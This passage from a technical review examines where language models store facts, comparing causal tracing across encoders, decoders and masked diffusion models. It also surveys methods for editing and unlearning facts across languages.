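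Model size can affect tracing results. mGPT has about seven times as many parameters as mBERT, and larger models tend to recall more facts and give correct answers higher probabilities. Tracing produces a taller peak when a model gives the correct answer a high probability, so a weaker model may appear to spread recall over more layers.

The training text could also affect depth. mGPT, unlike mBERT, was trained on web pages, which repeat well-known facts in many wordings. This repetition might lead a model to develop several ways of retrieving the same answer, at different depths. The mix of languages especially affects readouts. English words dominate the upper layers of Llama 2, so a readout that looks for the Hindi answer would find it only near the output, even if the model had recalled the fact much earlier.

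A tokeniser that splits names into more pieces could delay recall, since the model has to combine the pieces before it can retrieve a fact. In *Alignment without Transfer*, changing the tokeniser moved the alignment of English and German by up to three layers.

The position of the answer affects both how a model recalls a fact and where researchers measure that recall. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) found in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* that in decoders, information from the relation reaches the answer position before information from the subject does. An encoder need not follow that order when the blank is at the start of the sentence. Researchers also measure at different tokens. Dai and colleagues scored BERT's neurons only at the mask, whereas ROME and MEMIT work with the last token of the subject. Studies could therefore locate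 facts in the top layers of an encoder and the middle layers of a decoder even if both models recalled facts in the same way.

The last difference is fine-tuning. Encoders are poor at generating text, so editing experiments often begin by fine-tuning one to judge whether statements are true. According to *The Effect of Masking Strategies on Knowledge Retention by Language Models* (2023), work from 2020 found most of BERT's factual knowledge in its later layers, which are also the layers that fine-tuning changes most. An edit to the last layers of a fine-tuned encoder may change how it judges statements without changing the stored fact.

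### Matched pairs of decoders and mask-filling models

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Haewon Park and Yohan Jo, June 2026) comes closest to a controlled test. It compares decoders with masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in a row of mask tokens over several steps. Like mBERT, these models attend in both directions and learn by restoring masked tokens. However, mBERT's training masked about 15% of the tokens each time, while a diffusion model's training masks anywhere from none to all of them.

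The two main pairs are Llama 3 8B with LLaDA 8B, and Qwen2.5 7B with Dream 7B. The models in each pair have the same number of layers and a similar number of parameters. LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, while Dream's developers started from Qwen2.5's finished weights. Park and Jo also tested LLaDA-1.5, a further-trained version of LLaDA, and two smaller or older conversions, DiffuLLaMA (from LLaMA 2 7B) and DiffuGPT-m (from GPT-2 medium).

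For causal tracing, they used English facts that each model answered correctly with a single token. They put eight mask tokens after each prompt for the masked models and read the answer at the first one. Noise does more damage in some models than in others, so they measured what share of the lost probability returned:

recovery = 100 × (P(restored) − P(corrupted)) / (P(clean) − P(corrupted))

If noise lowers the probability of "Ottawa" from 0.60 to 0.05 and a restored state raises it to 0.35, the recovery is 0.30 / 0.55, or about 55%.

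All four main models had an early site in the MLPs of the early to middle layers, at the subject's last token, and a late site at the answer, where attention mattered most. Two-way attention and mask-filling therefore do not by themselves move recall to the last layers.

The early peak was lower and more diffuse in the masked models. To check whether lower confidence alone explained this, Park and Jo compared the models in each pair on facts to which both gave similar probabilities. The table shows the highest recovery at the early site, in per cent, for three of their nine probability bands.

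| Probability of the right answer | Llama 3 | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 71 | 21 | 84 | 34 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 76 | 19 | 66 | 41 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 86 | 49 | 93 | 67 |

The masked model had the lower peak in every band. Higher confidence generally raised the peak but did not move it to other layers. Park and Jo conclude that masked models spread recall over more layers and positions. Another possible reason for the lower peak is that noise added to the subject also reaches the words before it in a two-way model, so restoring one state leaves more of the damage.

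Park and Jo then checked the location in LLaDA and Dream with a gradient method and by switching off ten MLP layers at a time. Both methods agreed closely with tracing, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. They calculated gradients at every token and found the largest ones at the last token of the subject, concentrated in the early to middle layers. Their gradient method is simpler than integrated gradients and scores the whole output of an MLP instead of single neurons. Even so, the result suggests that Dai and colleagues may have found BERT's neurons near the top partly because they looked only at the mask.

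Edits pointed to the same region. Park and Jo used MEMIT to change 500 facts at once and tried every block of four neighbouring layers. Counting from layer 0, the best blocks were:

| Model | Layers in the model | Best layers to edit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 1 to 4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 32 | 4 to 7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 7 to 10 |
| Dream 7B | 28 | 4 to 7 |

The best block lies deeper in LLaDA than in Llama 3 but shallower in Dream than in Qwen2.5, so the change of design did not shift it consistently. The exact layer numbers are weak evidence, since edits worked well over a wide range of layers. Edit success by layer had a correlation of only 0.33 with the tracing results in Dream, compared with 0.98 in LLaDA. The mismatch in Dream resembles what Hase and colleagues found in GPT-J.

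### Edits to longer answers

The two kinds of model differed much more in how well edits worked on multi-token answers. Park and Jo edited 200 facts at each answer length and measured how often the model then gave the new answer. The last two columns show results for the masked models with a corrected editing method.

| Tokens in the new answer | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | LLaDA | Dream | LLaDA, repaired | Dream, repaired |
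|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 100% | 92% | 97% | – | – |
| 2 | 95% | 99% | 60% | 88% | 87% | 99% |
| 3 | 92% | 97% | 33% | 47% | 76% | 90% |
| 4 | 89% | 95% | 27% | 34% | 73% | 80% |

The cause is how MEMIT searches for the new value. In a decoder, it looks for a value that makes the model predict each token of the answer from the tokens before it, which is also how the model later generates the answer. The direct equivalent for a masked model is to look for a value that makes it predict all the answer's tokens at once while all of them are masked. But the model usually fills in one token at a time, so after the first step its input contains a mix of words and masks that the search did not cover.

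To test this explanation, Park and Jo took edits to LLaDA that had worked when the whole answer was masked, then revealed the correct first token. In 33% to 53% of cases, depending on the answer's length, the model got at least one of the remaining tokens wrong. Many failed answers were partly right. When the new answer was "trance", made up of the tokens "tr" and "ance", LLaDA sometimes produced "dance" or "trit".

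The repair changes only the search. The first step still masks the whole answer, but each later step reveals a random selection of its tokens and looks for a value that makes the model predict the rest. The search also takes more steps, but this explains little of the improvement. On four-token answers, LLaDA reached 39% with the extra steps alone and 73% with the full repair. A gap between the masked models and the decoders remained for the longest answers.

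This problem could be mistaken for a difference in where facts are stored. Anyone who edits mBERT with all the blanks masked and then has it fill them one by one would face the same mismatch. Because mBERT splits "Hambourg" into several tokens but keeps "Hamburg" whole, an edit might fail in French for this reason alone. The failure would not be evidence about which layer stores the fact or whether the two languages share it.

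### What the matched pairs leave open

LLaDA and Dream have about 40 times as many parameters as mBERT and, unlike mBERT, were trained to generate long texts. The tests used facts in English, so they cannot show whether a masked model recalls facts at the same depth in Hindi as in English, or whether it shares them between languages.

Neither main pair isolates the architecture, either. Dream started with Qwen2.5's weights and may have kept a recall site that formed while the model was still a decoder. Qwen2.5 and Dream both have a smaller early peak in attention, which Park and Jo attribute to this common origin. LLaDA did not begin as a decoder, but its training text differed from Llama 3's. The agreement between the pairs is still useful evidence because LLaDA developed the early site without inheriting it.

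The same site can also work differently in the two designs. Yuchen Guo and colleagues studied LLaDA in more detail in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, this time hiding the subject with mask tokens instead of adding noise. They restored different parts of the model and measured how much of the answer's lost probability returned:

| Part of LLaDA restored | Recovery |
|---|---|
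| Attention in layer 0 | 23.8% |
| MLPs in layers 1 to 8 | 78.1% |
| Both of these | 94.3% |
| Everything in layers 0 to 8 | 93.6% |

Next, Guo and colleagues limited which words the subject could attend to in layer 0. When it could attend only to the relation words, the layer's attention kept 84% of its effect. In LLaDA, the vector for "Canada" therefore already contains information about "capital" when the MLPs look up the fact, even if "capital" comes later in the sentence. This is impossible in a decoder, where a word cannot attend to later words. Guo and colleagues did not run these tests on a decoder and take their account of decoders from earlier studies.

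They also found a second peak at the subject in layers 18 to 25, but no single MLP layer there had an effect above about 3%. The peak appeared because the ten-layer windows added up many small contributions. Other studies that restore layers in groups could produce similar peaks.

If the key for a fact depends on how the relation is worded, an edit should work less well when the wording changes. Guo and colleagues measured this in LLaDA using essentially the ratio from the ROME formula, which is 1 when an edit carries over fully. After an edit written in only one direction, the ratio was about 0.6 for rephrased questions but 0.08 for reversed ones, such as asking which country has Ottawa as its capital. Adding keys for the reversed direction raised the ratio for reversed questions to 0.56. If mBERT works in a similar way, relation words in another language would change the key at "Canada"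 even when they come after the name and "Canada" is spelled the same. An encoder might then seem to store facts separately for each language because its keys are sensitive to wording.

### Differences among decoders

Recall also varies between models that share the same attention pattern and training objective. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 decoders from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They traced 100 English facts that the models answered correctly and looked at the last token of each fact's subject.

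In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, restoring states after adding noise had the largest effect in the early MLPs. This agrees with Meng and colleagues' original tracing of GPT-2 XL, in which restoring MLPs at the early site raised the answer's probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, and restoring attention raised it by only 1.6. But in Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers stood out.

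A second test gave a different result. Choe and colleagues restored the subject's state but kept the damaged output of either attention or the MLP in the layer where that component's effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much of the recovery disappeared.

| Model | Layers | Loss with damaged attention | Loss with damaged MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 31.32% | 69.52% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16 | 10.82% | 89.40% |
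| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 8.25% | 83.55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28 | −0.14% | 83.60% |

By this measure, the MLPs matter most in all four models. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underrates attention because information can bypass a damaged attention layer. They therefore ran a third test, setting the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero at the subject and counting how many of the model's top 50 words still related to the subject. Zeroing early attention reduced this number substantially in the two Qwen-based models.

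They conclude that the Qwen-based models store many of their facts in early attention layers. This is hard to accept because damaging the MLPs causes large losses. Attention may instead bring together information that the MLPs need, as in Guo and colleagues' account of LLaDA. That information cannot just be the pieces of a long name, since the difference between the families remained when every subject was a single token.

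Models within a family also differ. Early attention also contributed in GPT-2 Large, and the third test pointed to early attention in LLaMA-3.2-3B. Choe and colleagues examined MLP width, the number of attention heads, attention type, tokeniser and vocabulary size as possible causes, but no single factor explained the pattern. The pattern did tend to follow a model's origin, as DeepSeek models built on Qwen mostly resembled Qwen and the one built on LLaMA resembled LLaMA.

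The multilingual decoders XGLM and EuroLLM also differ from each other, since only EuroLLM had an early MLP site. A comparison between mBERT and one decoder, such as mGPT, therefore cannot establish how encoders differ from decoders in general, because the difference may be no larger than that between two decoders.

Models with very different designs can also have the same site. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) traced 400 facts through Mamba, a left-to-right model that does not use attention. Restoring states at the last token of the subject in the early to middle layers again had a strong effect. One reason may be that a left-to-right model has not processed the whole name before this token. That would not explain why LLaDA, a two-way model, also has the site, since it can use the whole name at any of the name's tokens.

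### Encoders and decoders trained on the same text

The best test would use an encoder and a decoder that differ only in attention pattern and training objective. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) provides such pairs for English, the Ettin models, which range from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. At each size, the encoder and decoder have the same layer count, widths and tokeniser, and were otherwise trained in the same way on the same text, so none of these factors could cause a difference between them.

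The project compared how well the models perform tasks, not where they store facts. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the largest decoder answered 29.3% correctly and the matching encoder 7.6%. This gap may overstate the difference in stored knowledge, because Weller and colleagues had the encoder generate text in a way it was not trained to. They put three masks at the end of the question, had the model fill the first one, and repeated the process. On ARC, a set of science questions with fixed answer choices, the gap was much smaller. The decoder scored 39.7% and the encoder 37.3%.

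The Ettin suite also includes models that switched objective after their original training. Weller and colleagues trained decoders to fill masks with two-way attention and encoders to predict the next word, in most cases on 50 billion more tokens. Tracing the same facts through all four versions would show whether a recall site moves when the objective changes or stays where it first formed, which the comparison between Qwen2.5 and Dream cannot settle. Weller and colleagues also released more than 200 checkpoints from each model's training, so researchers could look for when the recall sites of an encoder and a decoder begin to differ.

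Even this test could not separate the effect of the attention pattern from that of the training objective. It also would not answer the question for multilingual models, because Ettin was trained mainly on English text. No one appears to have published causal tracing of facts on mBERT, XLM-R or any other BERT-type model, in one language or several. The closest multilingual evidence comes from mT5, where the early site covered every layer of the two-way encoder, but mT5 also has a decoder, which produces the answer.

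The multilingual encoder mmBERT is a starting point for a matched comparison. Marone and colleagues based its training on the Ettin recipe, and its base version has the same number and width of layers as the Ettin pair with 150 million parameters, but a different vocabulary and training text. A decoder with mmBERT's shape and tokeniser, trained on the same text, would let researchers trace one set of facts through both designs in many languages.

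## What this means for editing a fact in every language

If English and Hindi use the same components for a fact, editing those components should change the answer in both languages. If each language has its own copy, an English edit should not change the Hindi answer. Several teams have therefore used editing to test whether languages share components.

Testing an English edit in Hindi does not settle whether the two languages share one stored copy of the fact. The edit may fail in Hindi even if they do, since an edit can fail even in its own language when the question is merely rephrased. An edit can also work in Hindi without any sharing, if the editing method has learned to change both copies.

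### Trained editors for mask-filling models

On the encoder side, the broadest test comes from Xu, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Language Anisotropic Cross-Lingual Model Editing*, a different team from the one that projected Chinese questions onto English. They worked with a multilingual mask-filling model and with trained editors, which learn how to change another model's weights. MEND, the most successful one, starts from the gradient that ordinary training would use to teach the model the new answer. For one MLP matrix, this gradient is a product of two vectors:

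∇W = xᵀδ

Here x is the input to the matrix and δ is the gradient at its output. MEND transforms x and δ, multiplies them again and uses the result as the weight change, without anyone having to locate the fact first.

At each training step, Xu and colleagues drew three languages at random. They trained the editor to change a fact in the first language so that the model gave the new answer in the second and kept its answer to an unrelated question in the third. For comparison, they also trained editors on English alone. They then made edits in English and tested them on mLAMA questions in 53 languages.

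| Editor | Languages in training | New answer given | Unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | – | 21.94% | 55.69% |
| KnowledgeEditor | English | 37.18% | 50.19% |
| KnowledgeEditor | all | 64.69% | 53.00% |
| MEND | English | 24.76% | 61.09% |
| MEND | all | 99.58% | 75.76% |

The English-only version of MEND is the better test of whether languages share stored facts, because it was not trained to change answers in other languages. Its edits changed only about a quarter of the answers, which would be unlikely if the model read a fact from the same weights in the same way for every language. The 99.58% result is much weaker evidence about storage, since training in many languages could teach an editor to change several separate copies at once.

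The task was also easier than it sounds. Matching names across languages is difficult, so the team always counted the name used in the edit as the right answer. After an English edit, the right answer in a Chinese sentence was still the English name, so the model didn't need to find the Chinese name, a step that many decoders get wrong.

In a second experiment, the editor also learned a mask for each language in which someone might make an edit:

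mask(x) = x + m ⊙ x

The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each element of x, and ⊙ multiplies element by element, so the mask can at most double an element's weight. A second mask does the same for δ. A penalty on non-zero mask values pushes the editor to emphasise only a few elements per language.

When edits came from all 53 languages, the masks raised MEND's success score (the harmonic mean of the two percentages in the table) from 78.92 to 80.47 and KnowledgeEditor's from 48.29 to 53.34. The third editor in the study also improved, but all these gains are small compared with the gain from multilingual training, which had raised MEND's score for English edits from 35.24 to 86.05.

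Xu and colleagues see the masks as exploiting "language anisotropy", a model's tendency to use a different subset of its parameters for each language. The masks they inspected, from an editor for a sentence-classification task, were nearly identical across languages in most dimensions and differed in small subsets. This is consistent with languages sharing most of what the editor adjusts, but it does not show that they share facts. The mask depends on the language of the edit, not the language of the question, so it cannot show where the model looks up the answer to a question in Hindi. Some of the gain may also come from giving the editor more parameters, and a comparison with a single mask for all languages would help to rule that out.

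### Consistent answers and shared storage in decoders

A decoder that names the right capital in both English and Russian may have learned it twice. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, set out to separate consistent answers from shared storage. Their data set, CLIKE, has about 35,000 facts in 13 languages and seven scripts, with three phrasings of each question. For any two languages, they calculated two percentages:

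consistency = facts known in both languages ÷ facts known in the first

sharing = edits that work in both languages ÷ edits that work in the first

For the second measure, they took 500 facts that a model knew in each language and replaced each answer with a false one of the same type, such as another city of birth. An edit counted as shared if the model gave the same false answer in the other language. They tested six decoders with 7 billion parameters using ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning. The three methods gave similar patterns, with a correlation of 0.87. The main results come from MEMIT.

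BLOOM had the highest scores for pairs of languages with different scripts. It was consistent on 36% of facts, but only 8.4% of edits carried over. Mistral scored highest for pairs with the same script, with 54.7% consistency and 37.6% of edits carrying over. The two measures sometimes ranked pairs in opposite orders. For example, Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian were more consistent with Latin-script languages than with one another, but edits carried over better among the three.

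Ifergan and colleagues conclude that consistent answers do not imply a shared representation. This seems right, but their sharing score reflects shared spelling as well as shared storage. English, French, Italian and Spanish often write names identically, so an Italian question about Bach contains almost the same tokens as an English edit about him, and "Leipzig" is the right output in both languages. This may be why Mistral, which the team classes as an English model, did best between languages that share a script. Spelling cannot explain everything, however, since 28% of the edits made to BLOOM in Italian carried over to Hindi.

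Additional training in a second language did little to close the gap. One of the six models was a version of Mistral further trained on Hebrew and English. Edits worked well in the language they were made in (90% in Hebrew and 83% in English), but only 10% of the Hebrew edits carried over to English and 6% of the English edits carried over to Hebrew.

Comparing such numbers with results for rephrased questions helps to interpret them. In *Breaking Boundaries*, Banerjee, Halder and colleagues (2024) edited facts either in the language of the question or in English. The table shows the proportion of questions to which TowerInstruct, a multilingual decoder based on Llama 2, gave the new answer after editing with ROME.

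| Language of the question | Original wording, edit in that language | Original wording, edit in English | Rephrased, edit in that language | Rephrased, edit in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Italian | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| French | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

An edit made in German looks far better than one made in English when the German question keeps its original wording, but the two are almost equal once the question is rephrased. Much of the apparent barrier between these languages is therefore a failure to generalise beyond the exact words of the edit, which also happens within a single language. Banerjee and colleagues emphasise the differences between languages and do not draw this comparison.

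For Tamil and Kannada, the gap between English edits and edits in the language itself is too large for wording to explain. English edits changed at most 1% of answers, while the better of the two editing methods changed 48% with edits in Tamil and 21% with edits in Kannada. The team used a different model for each of these languages, so differences between the models may contribute to the gap.

### Why Chinese and English edits simply add up

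Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*, examined the weight changes. Most multilingual tests of editing are translations of English data sets, so the researchers wrote 1,010 false facts in Chinese with the help of DeepSeek-R1, then produced English versions. One edit changes the main economic form of medieval Europe from manorialism to industrial manufacturing. They used MEMIT to install 1,000 of these facts at once, in Chinese, in English or in both. The table shows the percentage of answer tokens that matched the new answer.

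| Model | Language of the edits | Chinese questions | English questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Chinese | 63.21 | 19.55 |
| Llama 3 8B | English | 44.42 | 75.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | both | 63.21 | 72.73 |
| Qwen2 7B | Chinese | 67.56 | 22.36 |
| Qwen2 7B | English | 46.60 | 80.69 |
| Qwen2 7B | both | 63.92 | 82.13 |

MEMIT's edits to Llama 3 probably carried over very little between English and Chinese, although English edits seem to carry over about twice as well as Chinese edits. Another method in the study, PMET, had almost no effect on Llama 3. Whichever language it edited in, the scores stayed at about 42% to 43% for Chinese and just under 20% for English. The model probably scores about that much without any successful edit, because a wrong answer can still match some of the tokens. MEMIT's scores in the language it hadn't edited were close to these baselines.

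To explain this, Hu and colleagues compared the changes that MEMIT made to one MLP matrix in layer 12 of Llama 3 when editing in Chinese and in English. They treated each change as one long vector and calculated the cosine between the two, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The cosines were between 0.027 and 0.042. When they edited in both languages together, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate changes, with a cosine above 0.976.

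A two-dimensional example, which leaves out the matrix C from the ROME formula, shows how this can happen. Suppose the English question about Canada's capital produces the key k = (1, 0) at the edited layer, and the Chinese question produces q = (0.2, 0.98). Both have a length of about 1, and their cosine is 0.2. The edit adds r = (1, 0) to the layer's output for the English key, but only 0.2 × r = (0.2, 0) for the Chinese key.

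Suppose an edit made directly in Chinese would have added s = (0.2, 0.98). The English edit supplies all of the first component and none of the second. Making the two keys identical would not solve the problem, because the edit would then add (1, 0), whose second component is still zero.

Verma and colleagues derive a general formula for what is missing:

(length of missing part ÷ length of r)² = (γ − α)² + ρ²

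Here α is the ratio from the ROME formula, the share of the English change that reaches the other language's key. A direct edit would add a vector with two parts, one along r with relative length γ and one at a right angle to r with relative length ρ. In the example, α and γ are both 0.2 and ρ is 0.98, so the missing part is 0.98 times as long as r.

For a single ROME edit, the cosine between two weight changes equals the cosine between the added vectors multiplied by the cosine between the C-adjusted keys. In the example, this is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is within the range Hu and colleagues measured. Two languages whose keys and values differ only moderately can therefore produce edits that look almost unrelated.

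Near-orthogonal edits are weaker evidence for separate storage than they appear. The two edits target different output words, one Chinese and one English, so we should expect their directions to differ somewhat even if the model stores the fact once. Comparing two English phrasings of the same edit would show how much of the difference comes from language. The team also chose layer 12 because Chinese and English differed more there than in the other three layers it examined.

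The fact that the Chinese and English changes add up to the combined change proves even less, because MEMIT's formula sums one term for each question and then applies a common correction. The combined change would point in the direction of their sum even if the two changes pointed in exactly the same direction. The more useful result in practice is that editing in both languages works in both, with little loss compared with editing in one.

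Verma and colleagues measured the same mismatch on Llama 3.1 8B with ROME, for German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. Around layers 16 to 20, ρ was about 0.9. To test whether a poor choice of layer caused this, they picked the best of seven layters separately for each of 82 facts. ρ fell by 0.09 to 0.14 but was still between 0.77 and 0.80. They also could not predict the vector that another language needed from the English one. Their best predictors explained less than 4% of its variation.

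### How separate edits fit with a common space

These results seem to contradict the patching experiments on EuroLLM and the object phase in Llama 2 and BLOOM, which suggest that models pass through similar states in different languages before answering. Both can be true if different languages use different keys to enter a common process, as the low α for Hindi and Urdu suggests.

Verma and colleagues also tested a remedy that follows from this account. They trained layers 16 to 25 of Llama 3.1 so that the final token of a subject produced similar MLP activations in different languages, then repeated the English edits. An edit counts as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one.

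| Language of the question | α before | α after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 | 0.858 | 72.62% | 61.17% |
| Hindi | 0.025 | 0.618 | 49.61% | 50.19% |
| Urdu | 0.015 | 0.517 | 46.70% | 59.22% |
| Chinese | 0.086 | 0.579 | 33.59% | 39.51% |

After the training, much more of each edit reached the other languages, but success rose clearly only in Urdu and Chinese and fell in German. So different keys are only part of the problem. The training also lowered scores by 4 to 8 percentage points on XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

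The Urdu result also raises doubts about the geometric explanation. Using the reported averages in the formula above, the missing part for Urdu grows from about 0.90 to 0.99 times the length of r, although edits became more successful. Across facts, the correlation between the size of the missing part and the loss in performance was only 0.10 to 0.22. An edit evidently does not have to reproduce the change that a direct Urdu edit would make, because many different vectors can lead to the same answer. Two edits can therefore point in different directions even if the model has only one copy of the fact.

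Another possibility is that the edits miss what the languages share. The easiest solution to ROME's search may be a vector that promotes the English word "Toronto" whenever "Canada" appears, without altering what the model has stored about Canada's capital. Niu and colleagues' test with reversed sentences pointed to edits of this kind, which would do little to change the answer to a question in Hindi. Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing does not predict where edits work adds to the doubt. The search over seven layers makes it less likely that the edits were simply at the wrong depth, but every edit in it used ROME and targeted the same part of the network.

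Script is the third candidate, though it may be why the keys differ. *Editing Across Languages*, a survey of multilingual editing by Durrani, Mousi and Dalvi (2025), reports that Tamayo and colleagues (2024) found edits transfer better when the subject's name has similar representations in the two languages. The survey ranks the relatedness of languages above script as a predictor of transfer, whereas CLIKE points to script. The two are hard to separate because related languages often share an alphabet and many spellings. Writing the English name inside a Hindi question could separate them, since it keeps the language but removes the difference in the subject's tokens. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) illustrates transfer with an English edit about where Carl Sagan worked and a question in Spanish. This is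 the easiest kind of case because the name is the same in both languages.

The simplest explanation for the CLIKE results and the low α in Hindi and Urdu is that different tokens lead to different keys. The alignment experiment shows that this explanation is incomplete, and an editor that promotes particular words would explain at least some of the rest.

### Carrying an edit into every language

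Someone who wants to correct a fact in every language can look for the parts of the model that languages share, edit each language separately, train the model to apply corrections across languages, or keep the corrections outside the model. Each approach depends less than the one before it on knowing where the model stores the fact.

When Cao and colleagues edited shared neurons in mBERT and three decoders, the edits carried across seven languages, but about nine in ten unrelated answers changed as well. Durrani and colleagues report in their survey that the method Zhang and colleagues built on their frequently active neurons leaves unrelated answers fully intact. They attribute this to the method storing the new activations outside the model and inserting them only when the subject's name appears in the prompt. Its precision therefore comes more from recognising a name than from finding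 the right neurons. Its lead over a multilingual version of MEMIT was also smaller on Llama 3.1 8B, at under 10 points, than on Bloomz-7B, where it was more than 25.

Editing a fact separately in each language requires a suitable layer, but the languages don't need to share components. In CLM-Bench, this worked for Chinese and English together but damaged other knowledge. After 1,000 facts were edited in both languages, Llama 3 preserved 63.43% of unrelated answers in Chinese, compared with 88.67% after the same number of English edits alone. Correcting a fact in 50 languages would also take 50 edits, each with a reliable translation.

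*Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces X-KDE, which trains a model once to follow corrections in its prompt instead of writing individual facts into its weights. In the first stage, the model is given a correction in English and a question in Chinese, and learns to answer in Chinese. Other examples pair a correction with an unrelated question, so the model also learns when to ignore the correction. The second stage trains the model to prefer an answer in the right language over flawed ones, such as one in English.

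With Llama 2 Chat 7B and English corrections, X-KDE had an F1 score of 94.81 on Chinese questions, compared with 49.94 for ROME and 52.05 for MEMIT. F1 gives credit for partly correct answers. A weak form of fine-tuning that barely worked in English also scored 51.81 in Chinese, so scores around 50 probably indicate little or no transfer. X-KDE kept its advantage in a test with 12 languages. On Thai questions, it scored 89.66 and ROME scored 35.44.

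The one-off training also lowered the model's score on an English test of common sense from 64.21 to 59.46, and on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 66.43 to 61.64. Several Chinese scores rose sharply, probably because Llama 2 had little earlier training in answering in Chinese. Without the examples that cross languages, the score on Chinese questions fell from 94.81 to 76.86. So the model could carry over many corrections from English without those examples, but training on them made it much more reliable.

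Retrieval can correct a model's answers without changing its weights. *CLICKER* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps corrections in a separate store, with 946 facts in the paper's tests. When a question arrives, a multilingual search model looks for the closest correction. If none is close enough, the language model answers as usual. Otherwise it receives the correction along with 16 worked examples, and a last step puts the answer into the language of the question. The method works entirely through prompts, so it also suits models whose weights are not public.

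They tested it with questions that resemble the edited one. After a correction that makes Indonesian the official language of the United Nations, for instance, the official language of South Africa should stay the same. For English corrections and questions in four other languages, the averages were:

| Model | Method | New answer given | Rephrased question | Unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
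| Qwen2.5 7B | ReMaKE, an earlier retrieval method | 82.00% | 74.25% | 12.75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CLICKER | 84.50% | 78.81% | 99.79% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ReMaKE | 84.63% | 73.13% | 21.79% |
| GPT-4o-mini | CLICKER | 94.50% | 92.06% | 99.33% |

Almost all of the improvement in the last column comes from deciding when not to insert a correction. When Jiang and colleagues inserted a correction into every prompt, the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same in Chinese fell from 98.00% to 0.10%. However, they had trained the search model on similar questions from the same benchmark, so it may be less accurate on other kinds of questions. They also tested only five languages, all of which have plenty of training text.

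Durrani and colleagues describe a trade-off: methods that protect unrelated facts tend to transfer edits poorly between languages. CLICKER largely avoids this trade-off on this benchmark by using one component to decide whether a correction applies and another to apply it. The next table compares four approaches on corrections tested in Chinese. The studies used different questions and scoring rules, so only large differences are meaningful.

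| Approach | Model | What it has to locate | New answer in Chinese | Unrelated Chinese answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, edit in English | Llama 2 Chat 7B | one layer | 49.94 | 97.70 |
| MEMIT, edits in both languages | Llama 3 8B | a few layers | 63.21 | 63.43 |
| X-KDE, correction in English | Llama 2 Chat 7B | nothing | 94.81 | 95.05 |
| CLICKER, correction in English | Qwen2.5 7B | nothing | 93.00 | 98.00 |

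The two approaches that ignore where a fact is stored give the best results, but they work only for models that can follow a correction in a prompt. mBERT and XLM-R cannot, so users of encoders still have to change weights. In Xu and colleagues' test, edits made with the multilingual version of MEND carried over to nearly every language, but they also altered about a quarter of unrelated answers, and the model gave the new name in the language of the edit.

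Questions that depend indirectly on a corrected fact remain difficult. When Wu and colleagues tested whether a model could use a correction to answer related questions, X-KDE's score in Chinese dropped from 94.81 to 77.43. A retrieval system must also recognise that the correction is relevant. A question about the mayor of Canada's capital, for example, may not look similar enough to a stored correction about which city is the capital.

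## What this means for unlearning a fact in every language

In the editing studies, the most reliable corrections put the new answer in the prompt and left the stored fact unchanged. This doesn't work when the fact itself must be removed, such as when someone asks a company to delete their private details from a model. A filter on the output can hide the details, but Bronec and Helcl (2026) point out in *Thesis Proposal* that anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter. Unlearning therefore has to change the weights, which makes it more important to know where the model stores the fact and whether each language has its own copy.

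### Success without a new answer

An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer, but unlearning has no new answer to check for, and a model that stops saying "Ottawa" may still store the fact. Unmodified, ROME and MEMIT cannot remove a fact, because they search for a value that makes the model produce a chosen answer. Some researchers use "I don't know" as that answer. Bronec and Helcl object that a model must still store some information about a person to refuse questions about them, and that such refusals can reveal whose data the model was trained on. They propose searching instead for a value that makes the old answer unlikely, but they have no results yet.

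A common definition of successful unlearning is that the model behaves like one trained on everything except the unwanted data. Retraining a large model to check this is too expensive, so most studies teach a model new facts and then try to remove some of them. The usual data set is TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), which has 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. They compare the result with a second model that was fine-tuned only on the remaining authors and so never learned about the others.

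TOFU's main test compares the two models' "truth ratios", the probability each assigns to wrong answers relative to a right one. The unlearning passes if a statistical test gives a p-value above 0.1. A pass means that the test found no clear difference, which doesn't prove that there is none.

The main training methods are:

- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, making the right answers less likely.
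- GradDiff does the same while training the model to keep other answers. Its loss is −α₁ × CE(forget) + α₂ × CE(retain), where CE is the ordinary training loss.
- NPO (negative preference optimisation) minimises (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), where p is the answer's probability now and p₀ its probability at the start. The pressure weakens as p falls, which makes the model less likely to collapse.
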